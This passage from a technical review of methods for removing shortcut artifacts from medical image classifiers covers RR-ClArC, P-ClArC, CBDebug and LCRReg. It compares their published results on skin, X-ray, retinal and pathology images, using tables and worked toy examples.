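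The method also worked when the only labelled images were benign lesions with and without bandages. With 50 such images in total, worst-group accuracy was 74.3% on ResNet50 and 51.6% on AlexNet. This is useful because developers are least likely to have images of malignant lesions with bandages.

Ahsan and colleagues report that accuracy stays level until more than 70% of the units are muted, so developers need not tune the share of muted units carefully. But it also means most units contribute little to the diagnosis or duplicate what others contribute, so the plateau is weak evidence that the muted units represent only the artifact. The researchers did not compare muting with P-ClArC, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the autoencoder and how much from changing activations at all.

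### Removing named concepts

Removing an artifact's influence is simplest in a concept bottleneck model. This kind of classifier first scores an image on a list of concepts a person can understand, then combines the scores into a diagnosis, usually with a single linear layer. If one of the concepts is "ruler", a developer can set its weight to zero.

Enouen and Galhotra explain in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (2025) why removing a concept is often not enough. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information. For example, if "ruler" is removed, "straight black lines" may still indicate that a ruler is present. The model may also have relied so heavily on the removed concept that it never learned to use the signs of disease.

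They demonstrated both problems on bird photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Six computer science students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant. Removing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9% in a model with roughly 10 to 30 concepts described in words. In a model with 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by small pieces of training images, accuracy on the worst group rose slightly, from 71.9% to 74.4%, perhaps because the model had more useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining after the removal raised the first model's accuracy to 33.2%, but also introduced new background concepts, such as "water" and "bamboo", in place of the removed ones.

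Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well. It uses the scores of the removed concepts as estimated artifact labels and gives each image a weight,

$$u_i = \frac{\eta(y_i, v_i)}{1 - \eta(y_i, v_i)}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct class and $v_i$ contains the scores of the removed concepts. A small classifier estimates $\eta$, the probability that a pair $(y_i, v_i)$ comes from a copy of the data with the classes shuffled at random. Pairs that are rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy get a high weight.

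For the symmetric Camelyon17 data described earlier, with 784 images that fit the colour pattern and 16 that break it, an ideal version of this classifier would give a weight of 0.51 to each image that fits and 25 to each exception. Each group would then have a total weight of about 400, so colour would no longer predict the diagnosis. The weakness of this approach is that half of the training signal would come from 16 images. To reduce this dependence, CBDebug blends the removed concepts into images that fit the pattern, for example by adding a picture of bamboo to a water bird's background.

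On the bird photographs, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9% for the model with few concepts and 79.4% for the model with many. The results on skin images were much weaker. There, GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, judged which concepts were irrelevant instead of the students. The test sets were designed to expose reliance on seven artifacts, including rulers, ink, hair and patches.

| Correction | AUC on skin images | Standard deviation over three training runs |
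|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Removing concepts | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Removing concepts, then ordinary retraining | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Removing concepts, then reweighting | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| CBDebug | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The uncorrected model ranked lesions in the wrong order more often than in the right one, and even CBDebug did only slightly better than chance. Removal alone had almost no effect on average, and its effect varied widely between runs. The judgements about which concepts to remove are also uncertain. For the concepts described in words, the students agreed only about half of the time on the bird photographs, and neither they nor the language model were a substitute for a dermatologist's knowledge of which features of a skin lesion are signs of disease.

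## Correcting by penalising sensitivity to a concept

P-ClArC and A-ClArC change the activations that reach the head. RR-ClArC (Right Reason ClArC) leaves the activations unchanged and penalises the head for responding to the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues based it on RRR, but they take the gradient with respect to the activations instead of the pixels and replace the mask with a CAV. Because it doesn't need a mask, RR-ClArC can target a colour cast.

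### The added loss

Suppose a developer could add a small amount $\epsilon$ of the artifact to an image. The activations would move from $a$ to $a + \epsilon h$, where $h$ is the CAV. Dividing the resulting change in the output by $\epsilon$, and letting $\epsilon$ shrink towards zero, gives

$$\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\tilde f(a + \epsilon h) - \tilde f(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla_a \tilde f(a) \cdot h .$$

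This is the sensitivity whose sign determines the TCAV score. RR-ClArC adds its square to the training loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, \ell\big(f(x_i), t_i\big) + \lambda \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x_i)) \cdot h\big)^2 \Big].$$

Squaring makes a fall in the output count as much as a rise, so the penalty is zero only when adding a small amount of the artifact would leave the output unchanged. The strength $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to diagnostic errors. The gradient can be computed for any image, so the penalty also applies to melanomas without a patch and works even if the data contain no melanoma with one.

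A fine-tuning step starts with a forward pass, which gives the activations and the output. A partial backward pass, from the output to the CAV layer, gives the gradient with respect to the activations. The program multiplies this gradient by the CAV, squares the result and adds it to the cross-entropy. A second backward pass computes how each weight in the head affects the total, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

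As with A-ClArC, the developer freezes the CAV layer and all the layers before it, so that the CAV continues to match the artifact.

### The two-number classifier under the penalty

The toy classifier for skin lesions has the score $a_1 + w a_2$, with a patch weight of $w = -2$ after ordinary training. Its gradient with respect to the activations is $(1, w)$ and the correct CAV is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is $w$ and the penalty is $\lambda w^2$. Let $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+2)^2$ stand in for the cross-entropy, since it is lowest at the weight that ordinary training chose. The total is then lowest where

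$$(w + 2) + 2\lambda w = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{-2}{1 + 2\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Patch weight | Melanoma with patch, $a_1 = 1.5$ | Benign lesion with patch, $a_1 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −0.67 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 10 | −0.10 | 1.40 | 0.40 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the classifier labels both lesions correctly, although it would still miss melanomas with a patch if $a_1$ were below 0.67. With $\lambda = 10$, it almost ignores the patch, and it wrongly flags the benign lesion because only the patch had kept that lesion's score below zero. The weight never reaches exactly 0, because the gradient of a squared penalty shrinks with the weight. A penalty on the absolute value, $\lambda |w|$, would make the weight exactly 0 at any $\lambda$ of 2 or more.

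A-ClArC changes the head's constant offset as well as the patch weight. In the earlier example, the offset accounted for half of the correction and the patch weight stopped at −1. RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along the CAV, which does not depend on the offset, so only a patch weight closer to zero can reduce the penalty.

Measurements on real networks agree with this. With VGG-16 on hand X-rays that Dreyer and colleagues had brightened, A-ClArC reduced the average size of the sensitivity by 44% and RR-ClArC by 92%. This comparison favours RR-ClArC because it minimises sensitivity, so accuracy on images with the artifact is a fairer test.

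### Choosing which diagnoses to correct

A network with several diagnoses has a score for each one, so the penalty needs a vector $m$ that combines them:

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \Big(\nabla_a \big[\, m \cdot \tilde f(a(x)) \,\big] \cdot h\Big)^2 .$$

The simplest choice is to set every entry of $m$ to 1, but then the effects on different diagnoses can cancel. Suppose the toy classifier had separate scores for "benign" and "malignant", and a patch raised the benign score by 1 and lowered the malignant score by 1. The sum of the scores would not change, so the penalty would be zero even though the network used the shortcut.

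Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each entry a random sign, 1 or −1, for every image. In this example, the penalty is 0 when the signs are equal and 4 when they differ. Each case occurs half of the time, so the average penalty is 2. In general, if $g_k$ is the sensitivity of the score for diagnosis $k$, the average penalty over the random signs is $\sum_k g_k^2$. Opposite effects no longer cancel, and the program still needs only one backward pass to compute the gradient.

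The third choice is to set one entry of $m$ to 1 and the others to 0, which corrects a single diagnosis. This is risky when there are only two diagnoses. If the penalty applied only to the "malignant" score, the network could avoid it by learning to add 2 to the "benign" score when the patch is present, and the diagnoses would be the same as before.

Correcting one class makes more sense when the same feature is misleading for one output but useful for another. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by putting a timestamp on half the pictures of tench, a freshwater fish. They also timestamped 0.1% of images from all classes and labelled those tench, which strengthened the shortcut. Then they found the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp to an image. For VGG-16, these included "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "web site", which a network can reasonably recognise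 by their text or digits.

On VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC lowered accuracy for these 20 classes on images without the timestamp. RR-ClArC caused a similar loss when it targeted all classes, but not when it targeted only "tench". RRR, which can also be limited to one class, preserved accuracy too. On ResNet-18, P-ClArC instead raised accuracy for the related classes. This can happen because P-ClArC adds some of the timestamp direction to images that have less of it than the average clean image.

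The experiment used everyday photographs, but the same conflict can occur in medicine. A network might detect both collapsed lungs and medical devices on a chest X-ray. A chest tube is the right evidence for a device but a misleading cue for a collapsed lung, so a developer would want to remove its influence only from the collapsed lung prediction.

### How much the settings matter

The choice of CAV had a large effect. In Dreyer and colleagues' tests on VGG-16 with three inserted artifacts, signal-CAVs again led to higher accuracy on biased images than CAVs from linear classifiers.

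The strength $\lambda$ matters just as much. As $\lambda$ increased, accuracy on biased images rose to a peak and then fell. Heatmaps showed the least relevance on the artifact near this peak. Beyond it, the heatmaps for hand X-rays and skin images no longer made sense.

Overshooting during training may be one reason why a strong penalty can fail even with a perfect CAV. Suppose each training step changes the toy classifier's $w$ by −0.1 times the slope of the total loss. When $\lambda = 1$, the distance to the final weight shrinks by 30% per step. When $\lambda = 10$, every step overshoots and the distance grows by 10%, so $w$ swings between positive and negative values and never settles. In the experiments, weak penalties needed more epochs (passes through the training data) to take effect, while stronger ones had converged after one. With very strong penalties, accuracy fell further the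 longer training continued. Overshooting or the loss of useful features could explain this.

There is no standard starting value for the penalty strength. Dreyer and colleagues tried strengths from 50 to $10^{12}$, and for the hand X-rays the best was $10^8$ on VGG-16 but $5 \times 10^{11}$ on EfficientNet-B0. Choosing a strength is difficult partly because the penalty depends on the scale of the activations and the length of the CAV. Doubling the CAV's length quadruples the penalty without changing the CAV's direction. Scaling every CAV to length 1 would remove this source of variation, but developers would still have to find the turning point on validation images in which the artifact is misleading. Delzer and Bender found this kind of tuning unreliable with validation sets that contained very few images from the rare groups.

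Other choices made less difference. Squaring the sensitivity, taking its absolute value and using the cosine similarity between the gradient and the CAV worked about equally well. Giving the entries of $m$ random signs worked slightly better than setting them all to 1. Dreyer and colleagues also tried replacing the raw scores with the summed log-probabilities that RRR uses. This strongly raised clean accuracy on the hand X-rays but did not remove the timestamp shortcut on ImageNet.

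### Training time

RR-ClArC's extra backward pass stops at the CAV layer, while RRR's continues to the pixels. On VGG-16, RR-ClArC increased training time by about 20% and RRR by about 73%, averaged over four image collections that differ widely.

| Images | Extra time with RR-ClArC (%) | Extra time with RRR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 10 | 49 |
| Hand X-rays | 2 | 62 |
| Skin lesions | 3 | 99 |
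| Faces | 67 | 84 |

The low figures for the medical images probably understate the extra computation. An epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the skin images took between 105 and 110 seconds on all three networks, although VGG-16 needs far more computation than the other two. This suggests that the computer spent most of its time loading images, which would hide much of the extra computation the penalty requires. The difference between the methods was largest on EfficientNet-B0, where an epoch on the skin images took 13 times as long with RRR as without it, but only 2.5% longer with RR-ClArC. A developer who has to try many values of $\lambda$ spends this extra time on each one.

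### Where the penalty falls short

RR-ClArC shares RRR's limitation to small changes, which *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls "infinitesimal". Suppose the toy classifier's head responded to the patch in a steep step,

$$\text{score} = a_1 - \frac{2}{1 + e^{-20(a_2 - 0.5)}} .$$

A patch would still lower the score by almost exactly 2. But every image has $a_2 = 0$ or $a_2 = 1$, where the curve is nearly flat. The sensitivity at both values is about −0.002, so the squared penalty is about 0.000003, which is too small to remove the shortcut. This cannot happen if the head is a single linear layer, because its gradient is the same everywhere. For other heads, a developer could penalise the change in the output when the activations move by the artifact's full effect, though Dreyer and colleagues did not test this.

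Using a single direction for every image is also a simplification. *Concept Gradient* (2022) avoids it by fitting a possibly nonlinear function to predict the concept and using its gradient at each image, so the direction can vary between images. The method is for explaining networks, and it is still unknown whether directions that vary in this way would improve a correction.

A low sensitivity along the CAV therefore does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues also corrected networks that had learned to use shirt collars as a sign that a person's hair was not blond. On EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC reduced the average sensitivity to practically zero, but the collar's share of the relevance in heatmaps fell only from 26% to 21%, a change within the measurement's uncertainty. The CAV may have captured only part of what the network used to recognise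 collars.

The frozen layers also still encode the artifact. In the toy classifier, $a_2$ is still 1 for an image with a patch, and only the head has learned to ignore it. If a hospital later fine-tuned the network on its own biased images without the penalty, the ordinary loss would move the patch weight back towards −2. Dreyer and colleagues note that developers could fine-tune all the layers afterwards on clean data. This would also let the early layers, no longer frozen, learn signs of disease they had missed.

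When the CAV overlaps with signs of disease, a stronger penalty removes more of them. The toy classifier shows how if the stand-in loss also covers the melanoma weight, whose starting value is 1. With starting weights $w_0$ and a CAV of length 1, the total is lowest at

$$w = w_0 - \frac{2\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda}\,(w_0 \cdot h)\,h .$$

As $\lambda$ grows, these weights approach those that P-ClArC gives. For the misaligned CAV (−0.6, 0.8), which reversed the diagnosis under P-ClArC, the melanoma weight is 0.12 at $\lambda = 1$ and turns negative at about $\lambda = 1.6$. A real cross-entropy loss would counter this reversal more strongly, because reversing the diagnosis misclassifies most training images. This protection is an advantage over P-ClArC, which has none, but it covers only the signs of disease that the classifier needs to classify the training images correctly. Pahde and colleagues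 warn in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that bias corrections in general risk "collateral damage" to valid concepts.

It is also unclear which layer to correct. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues applied the correction to VGG-16 after the 11th of its 13 convolutional layers for inserted artifacts and after the 12th for band-aids. Correcting at an earlier layer lets more of the network adapt but lengthens the extra backward pass.

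### Steering towards signs of disease

RR-ClArC requires someone to have identified the artifact. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, take the opposite approach and train the network to represent concepts that a doctor would want it to use. Their method, LCRReg, adds a loss that is low when an image's activations lie in the directions of those concepts:

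$$L_{\text{LCR}} = 1 - \frac{a \cdot \hat a}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert \hat a \rVert},$$

where $\hat a$ is the projection of the activations $a$ onto the space spanned by the wanted CAVs. If the wanted direction in the toy classifier is (1, 0), a melanoma with $a_1 = 1.5$ and a patch has a loss of 0.17, and the same melanoma without a patch has a loss of 0. The early layers are free to change, so training can reduce the loss by making $a_2$ smaller.

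CAVs for the wanted concepts need examples that isolate each concept, but real images often show several signs of disease at once. Corbetta and colleagues therefore made synthetic examples by cutting lesions out of annotated retinal photographs and pasting them into healthy ones. They pasted healthy tissue into other copies of the healthy photographs, so that the two sets differed mainly in the lesion. They made 128 pairs, and the main training images needed no concept labels.

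The researchers tested LCRReg on a ResNet50 that classified retinal photographs as healthy or showing diabetic retinopathy. They wanted the model to rely on the concept of microaneurysms, small bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of the disease. They added visual markers that correlated with the diagnosis in the training set, and swapped them between the diagnoses in the test set.

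When they tuned the settings on validation images with the same markers as the training images, LCRReg barely helped, because the tuning favoured networks that used the markers. LCRReg made the network considerably more robust to the swapped markers when they instead used settings from an experiment with simple shapes, which included a strong penalty from the start of training and CAVs computed only once. CAVs from linear classifiers worked best here, unlike in RR-ClArC. The researchers suggest that this kind of training works better with directions that separate images with and without a concept than with directions that describe the concept.

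The gains were small on photographs from other sources. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, for networks trained without added markers. PCBM-h turns a trained network into a concept bottleneck model and adds a correction for what the concepts miss.

| Model | Test images from the training collection | Average over five other collections |
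|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 96.8 | 57.2 |
| LCRReg | 94.7 | 58.3 |
| PCBM-h | 96.4 | 59.8 |
| PCBM-h and LCRReg | 95.2 | 61.2 |

The improvement was statistically significant, but guessing would score 50%, so even the best of these networks would be of little use at a new hospital. The network trained with LCRReg also scored about two points lower than the uncorrected network on familiar images.

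One weakness is that the loss is lower when activations lie in the wanted direction, whatever they represent. In the toy classifier, the early layers could lower the loss by encoding the patch in $a_1$. Corbetta and colleagues recognise that a network may hide a shortcut this way, and they tried to prevent it by training on the diagnoses and the concepts in separate stages. In the experiment with simple shapes, this did significantly worse than training on both together. The method also had minimal effect on ResNet152, the larger network they tried, in the diabetic retinopathy task, so it may need changes before it can correct large pretrained models.

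## Latent augmentation and gradient penalty compared

The main evidence on whether a gradient penalty corrects a classifier better than a change to its activations comes from three studies. In the study that introduced the gradient penalty, RR-ClArC, it beat A-ClArC and P-ClArC, which change activations, on almost every test. Its advantage was less clear in the two later studies. P-ClArC performed much better when researchers applied it only to some images or retrained the classifier's head after inserting it, and RR-ClArC was hard to tune with little data.

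### The original comparison

Dreyer and colleagues inserted artifacts into two sets of medical images. They brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one of the five age ranges the networks had to predict. In the skin lesion images, which covered eight diagnoses, they hid a text message in the pixel values of 8% of the melanomas (12.5% for ResNet-18). They then fine-tuned each trained network for ten epochs. The three ClArC methods all used a signal-CAV at the last convolutional layer. The table gives percent accuracy, and every biased test image contains the artifact.

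| Network | Method | Hand X-rays, clean | Hand X-rays, biased | Skin lesions, clean | Skin lesions, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Uncorrected | 78.8 | 49.8 | 76.2 | 34.9 |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 78.8 | 49.8 | 76.7 | 42.8 |
| VGG-16 | P-ClArC | 78.9 | 77.4 | 75.1 | 49.0 |
| VGG-16 | A-ClArC | 77.8 | 69.0 | 75.2 | 49.5 |
| VGG-16 | RR-ClArC | 78.8 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Uncorrected | 75.1 | 46.3 | 81.8 | 56.8 |
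| ResNet-18 | RRR | 74.5 | 47.9 | 78.7 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-18 | P-ClArC | 75.0 | 70.7 | 60.8 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-18 | A-ClArC | 74.8 | 57.4 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-18 | RR-ClArC | 71.1 | 74.2 | 78.5 | 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Uncorrected | 78.2 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 78.4 | 49.6 | 83.1 | 68.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | P-ClArC | 65.2 | 35.1 | 19.7 | 29.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | A-ClArC | 78.0 | 54.2 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
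| EfficientNet-B0 | RR-ClArC | 77.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 75.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased images in all six tests. The standard errors are about one point, so its lead over P-ClArC on the hand X-rays with VGG-16 is too small to be meaningful. Its lead over A-ClArC is larger, ranging from 3 to 17 points and averaging about 10.

RRR needed a mask covering the whole image because neither artifact has an outline. RRR did not improve accuracy on the brightened X-rays with VGG-16, but it raised accuracy on the images with hidden messages by 4 to 8 points. This fits the earlier calculation that a full mask penalises fine patterns much more heavily than overall brightness.

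The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images, most on skin lesions with EfficientNet-B0, where it fell from 84.2% to 78.7%. Accuracy on biased images rose by 12.7 points in the same test. If a share $p$ of a clinic's images contained the artifact, the correction would change overall accuracy by $12.7p - 5.5(1-p)$ points, which is positive only when $p$ is above about 30%. On VGG-16, the threshold is about 8%. A hospital might reasonably accept the correction at a lower share, because the shortcut's errors all fall on one group of patients.

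On the same network, P-ClArC's accuracy on clean skin images fell to 19.7%, far below the roughly 50% that a classifier would get by calling every lesion a melanocytic nevus. A-ClArC, which uses the same formula with a different reference point, kept an accuracy of 77.7%, probably because it retrains the head on the changed activations. Dreyer and colleagues also fine-tuned the P-ClArC network, but they did so before inserting the projection, so its head was never trained on projected activations. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against projection without retraining than against projection itself.

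Some features of the experiment's design favoured the penalty. The researchers tried 22 values of its strength $\lambda$ and kept the one that did best on validation images, whereas A-ClArC and P-ClArC had no comparable setting to adjust. They also used the same layer throughout, although a later study found that the choice of layer is P-ClArC's most important setting. The planted artifacts gave unusually accurate signal-CAVs, and those for a ruler or an ink mark may not be as accurate.

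The study included one naturally occurring artifact, shirt collars in photographs of faces. On images with collars, RR-ClArC scored 92.6% on VGG-16, 75.3% on ResNet-18 and 77.6% on EfficientNet-B0, compared with 90.4%, 62.9% and 60.6% for A-ClArC. The standard errors are about 2 to 3 points, so RR-ClArC's advantage is clear only on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. RRR, using masks computed from CAV heatmaps, came within about two points of RR-ClArC on all three networks. Penalising the pixels can therefore work about as well as penalising the concept when the artifact has an outline.

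### Projection applied to some images

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with RRR, P-ClArC and the reactive version of P-ClArC, which corrects an image only if a condition holds. They left out A-ClArC. They again planted artifacts for the controlled tests: a black circle in 20% of the melanomas, a timestamp on 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease, and extra brightness in 10% of the chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart.

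The black circle created a strong shortcut in every type of network they trained. When they added it to all the test images, accuracy on skin lesions fell from 85% to 25% for VGG16, from 87% to 28% for ResNet50 and from 81% to 27% for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. With the circle, ResNet50 misclassified 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanomas, up from 2% without it.

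The next table shows, in percentages, how well the corrected ResNet50 networks performed on clean images and how much of the relevance in their heatmaps still lay on the artifact. The X-ray artifact is brightness, which has no outline, so the X-rays have no relevance figure and no RRR result.

| Method | Clean accuracy, skin | Clean accuracy, endoscopy | Clean accuracy, chest X-rays | Relevance on circle | Relevance on timestamp |
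|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 84 | 97 | – | 53 | 45 |
| RR-ClArC | 86 | 97 | 82 | 42 | 34 |
| P-ClArC | 82 | 83 | 72 | 44 | 18 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87 | 97 | 81 | 42 | 19 |

P-ClArC again performed worst on clean images, though the drop was much smaller than on EfficientNet-B0. It scored 14 points lower than RR-ClArC on the endoscopy images and 10 points lower on the X-rays. Reactive P-ClArC avoided almost all of this loss. It also left much less relevance on the timestamp than the gradient penalty did, and about the same on the circle.

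Pahde and colleagues report that every method improved accuracy on biased images. Reactive P-ClArC reached 60% on skin images with the circle, 92% on endoscopy images with a timestamp and 76% on brightened X-rays. The original network reached only 28% on the skin images with the circle, but reactive P-ClArC was still 27 points less accurate on them than on clean skin images, so a good part of the shortcut's effect remained.

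RR-ClArC had better TCAV scores than both versions of P-ClArC. Its scores differed from the neutral value of 0.5 by 0.00 on the skin images, 0.07 on the endoscopy images and 0.00 on the X-rays. For both versions of P-ClArC, the differences were 0.07, 0.11 and 0.30.

This comparison is probably unfair to P-ClArC. The projection cancels any shift along its own CAV, so the sensitivity of the complete corrected network should be zero. Scores that still show a consistent influence were most likely measured on the head alone, after the projection. The same seems to have happened in the earlier study, where Dreyer and colleagues measured a 7% higher average sensitivity after P-ClArC than before any correction, on skin images with ResNet-18. P-ClArC does not change the head, so measuring only the head will make it look as if little has changed.

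TCAV scores aside, RR-ClArC and reactive P-ClArC perform about equally well on clean images, and reactive P-ClArC does better on the timestamp. But reactive P-ClArC depends on detecting when a correction is needed, and planted artifacts are probably easier to detect than most real ones. In Bareeva and colleagues' tests, a detector that worked well on the original images missed most of the reflections pasted into new images.

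### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender's study is the only one of the three that did not come from the developers of the ClArC methods. It tested how corrections perform when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. In all but one of the data sets, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. Every method started from the same biased network.

They used P-ClArC differently from Dreyer and colleagues. After inserting the projection, they fine-tuned the layers after it and stopped where average-group accuracy on the validation images was highest. They also searched for the best layer for the projection instead of choosing one in advance.

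The table shows the results on the medical images, with either the true group labels or those from SpRAy. Each cell lists average-group accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent. CFKD uses no group labels, so its figures are the same for both.

| Data and labels | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 symmetric, true labels | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
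| Camelyon17 asymmetric, true labels | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Camelyon17 asymmetric, SpRAy labels | 75.4 / 42.1 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicles, true labels | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, SpRAy labels | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.1 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

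On the symmetric version of Camelyon17, RR-ClArC had the best result on both measures. It raised average-group accuracy by 26 points in a network that had learned little except the colour of the stain. On the asymmetric version, where only the cancerous images are unevenly split between the hospitals, it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points but left the average unchanged, so it shifted errors away from the worst group without reducing them overall. CFKD also left the average unchanged, and it lowered worst-group accuracy. DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO all scored 81 to 82%.

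Delzer and Bender call CFKD the most consistently effective method, with RR-ClArC second, but this ranking holds for all nine of their data sets together, which include synthetic squares and photographs of faces as well as medical images. With true labels, the mean average-group accuracy over all nine is 84% for CFKD, 79% for RR-ClArC, 75% for P-ClArC, 71% for Group DRO and 69% for DFR. On the three medical sets, the means are 79% for both CFKD and RR-ClArC, 78% for Group DRO, 77% for P-ClArC and 76% for DFR. All five methods improve on the uncorrected networks' mean of 68%, but the medical results give little reason to prefer one over another.

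With true labels, RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on eight of the nine sets, but by 3 points or less on four of them. With SpRAy labels, P-ClArC did better on all three sets that used real photographs or tissue, and RR-ClArC did better only on the squares. The largest reversal was on the follicles, where RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network, and P-ClArC scored 78.3%.

The follicle results are imprecise. The test set has about 150 images, and the worst-group figures are consistent with groups of 24 and 27 images, in which one image changes the accuracy by about four points. Average-group accuracy then has a standard error of roughly four points. The gap between RR-ClArC and P-ClArC with true labels could easily be chance. The 9.5-point gap with SpRAy labels is less likely to be chance, but it comes from a single test.

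### Choosing settings from two images

Delzer and Bender attribute much of this inconsistency to the small number of validation images used to choose each method's settings. Even the uncorrected network for the symmetric Camelyon17 data had an average-group accuracy of 75.0% on those images, compared with 55.3% on the large test set. It had classified two validation images in one of the rare groups correctly by chance, which raised its average by 25 points.

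The problem gets worse as a developer tries more settings. Suppose one setting would correctly classify 80% of new patients from the rare groups, and 20 others would each correctly classify only 60%. The good setting has a $0.8^4$, or 41%, chance of getting all four rare validation images right. Each of the others has only a $0.6^4$, or 13%, chance, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is $1 - 0.87^{20}$, or about 94%. The developer would therefore often pick a bad setting with a perfect validation score. Real settings tend to fail on the same difficult images, so the developer's true odds are somewhat better. With 100 validation images in each rare group, the good setting would almost certainly score highest.

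P-ClArC alone had up to 156 combinations of settings: 13 positions for the projection, two diagnoses for computing the CAV, two kinds of CAV and three ways of summarising the activations. RR-ClArC added the strength of the penalty, the form of the loss and the weighting of the diagnoses.

Both methods lost accuracy this way. For the follicles with true labels, the P-ClArC network with the best validation score used a CAV from an SVM and scored 76.6% on the test images. With a signal-CAV and otherwise the same settings, it would have scored 81.1%. This 4.5-point difference is larger than the gap between P-ClArC and RR-ClArC on this data set, so choosing the signal-CAV would have reversed their order.

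Wrong labels on the validation images do further damage by leading researchers to choose a worse network. In the photographs of smiling faces with a watermark, RR-ClArC scored 57.0% with SpRAy labels and 68.7% with true ones. The gap came from the choice of network rather than a bad CAV. Another of the 20 top candidates, trained with the same SpRAy labels, would have done about as well as the best network with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a different one. For the follicles with SpRAy labels, the validation ranking of RR-ClArC's 20 top candidates had no useful relation to their test results.

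Prior knowledge did not help much in choosing the layer either. Delzer and Bender expected simple features to be easiest to remove in early layers and complex ones in late layers. For the brightness of the squares, the best place was right after the first convolutional layer, as they expected. For gender in the photographs of blond hair, the best place was position 4 of 12 in the symmetric data and position 6 in the asymmetric data, even though both versions contain the same kind of images and the same unwanted feature.

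### Whether the penalty is less stable

Delzer and Bender also consider RR-ClArC itself unstable. Small changes to its settings could cause large changes in accuracy, and settings that worked on one version of a data set could fail on the other. Its results sometimes changed by more than 10 points between true and SpRAy labels, while those of P-ClArC, which uses the same kind of CAV, varied less.

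The contrast is real but smaller than it sounds. RR-ClArC's largest drop was 11.7 points, on the smiling faces, and P-ClArC's was 9.0 points, on the asymmetric squares. The SpRAy labels for those squares were almost perfect, so label noise can hardly explain P-ClArC's drop. RR-ClArC's score also rose on the symmetric squares, from 79.6% with true labels to 86.8% with SpRAy labels. These differences suggest that any single score in the study could be off by several points for either method.

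The search may also have missed good values of $\lambda$. Delzer and Bender tried values between 0.1 and $10^7$, while the best values that Dreyer and colleagues list for medical images start at $10^8$. The two scales are not directly comparable, so the lower range may have been adequate. But if it was too low for some data sets, RR-ClArC would have left part of the shortcut in place, and a larger $\lambda$ might fix its failure on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data.

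The gradient penalty clearly takes more computation to tune. P-ClArC never needed more than 25 epochs of fine-tuning and usually finished in a minute or two. RR-ClArC took more than 200 epochs in some cases, and each epoch took 10 to 100% longer than ordinary training. Its slowest runs used roughly nine to sixteen times as much computation as P-ClArC's slowest, and this extra computation recurs for every combination of settings a developer tries. Group DRO needed several hundred epochs and sometimes over a thousand, but it had only one setting to adjust and finished within two hours on these small data sets.

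### Who tested what

None of the three studies is entirely neutral. The papers that introduced A-ClArC, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and the reactive version share several authors, and the comparison by Pahde and colleagues comes from the same group. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own newest method and have less reason to spend weeks tuning an older one. Delzer and Bender are somewhat more independent, but Bender is one of the creators of CFKD, which ranked first in their study. Both work at the Technical University of Berlin, where two of Dreyer's co-authors are also affiliated.

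CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because the network standing in for the human expert had learned from far more examples of the rare groups than the eight they had. CFKD also used this network's answers to determine when to stop training, so it didn't depend on two validation images per group. A good pathologist might give equally reliable answers, in which case the result is a fair estimate of what CFKD can do, but it is a less fair test of whether CFKD uses the same information better than the other methods.

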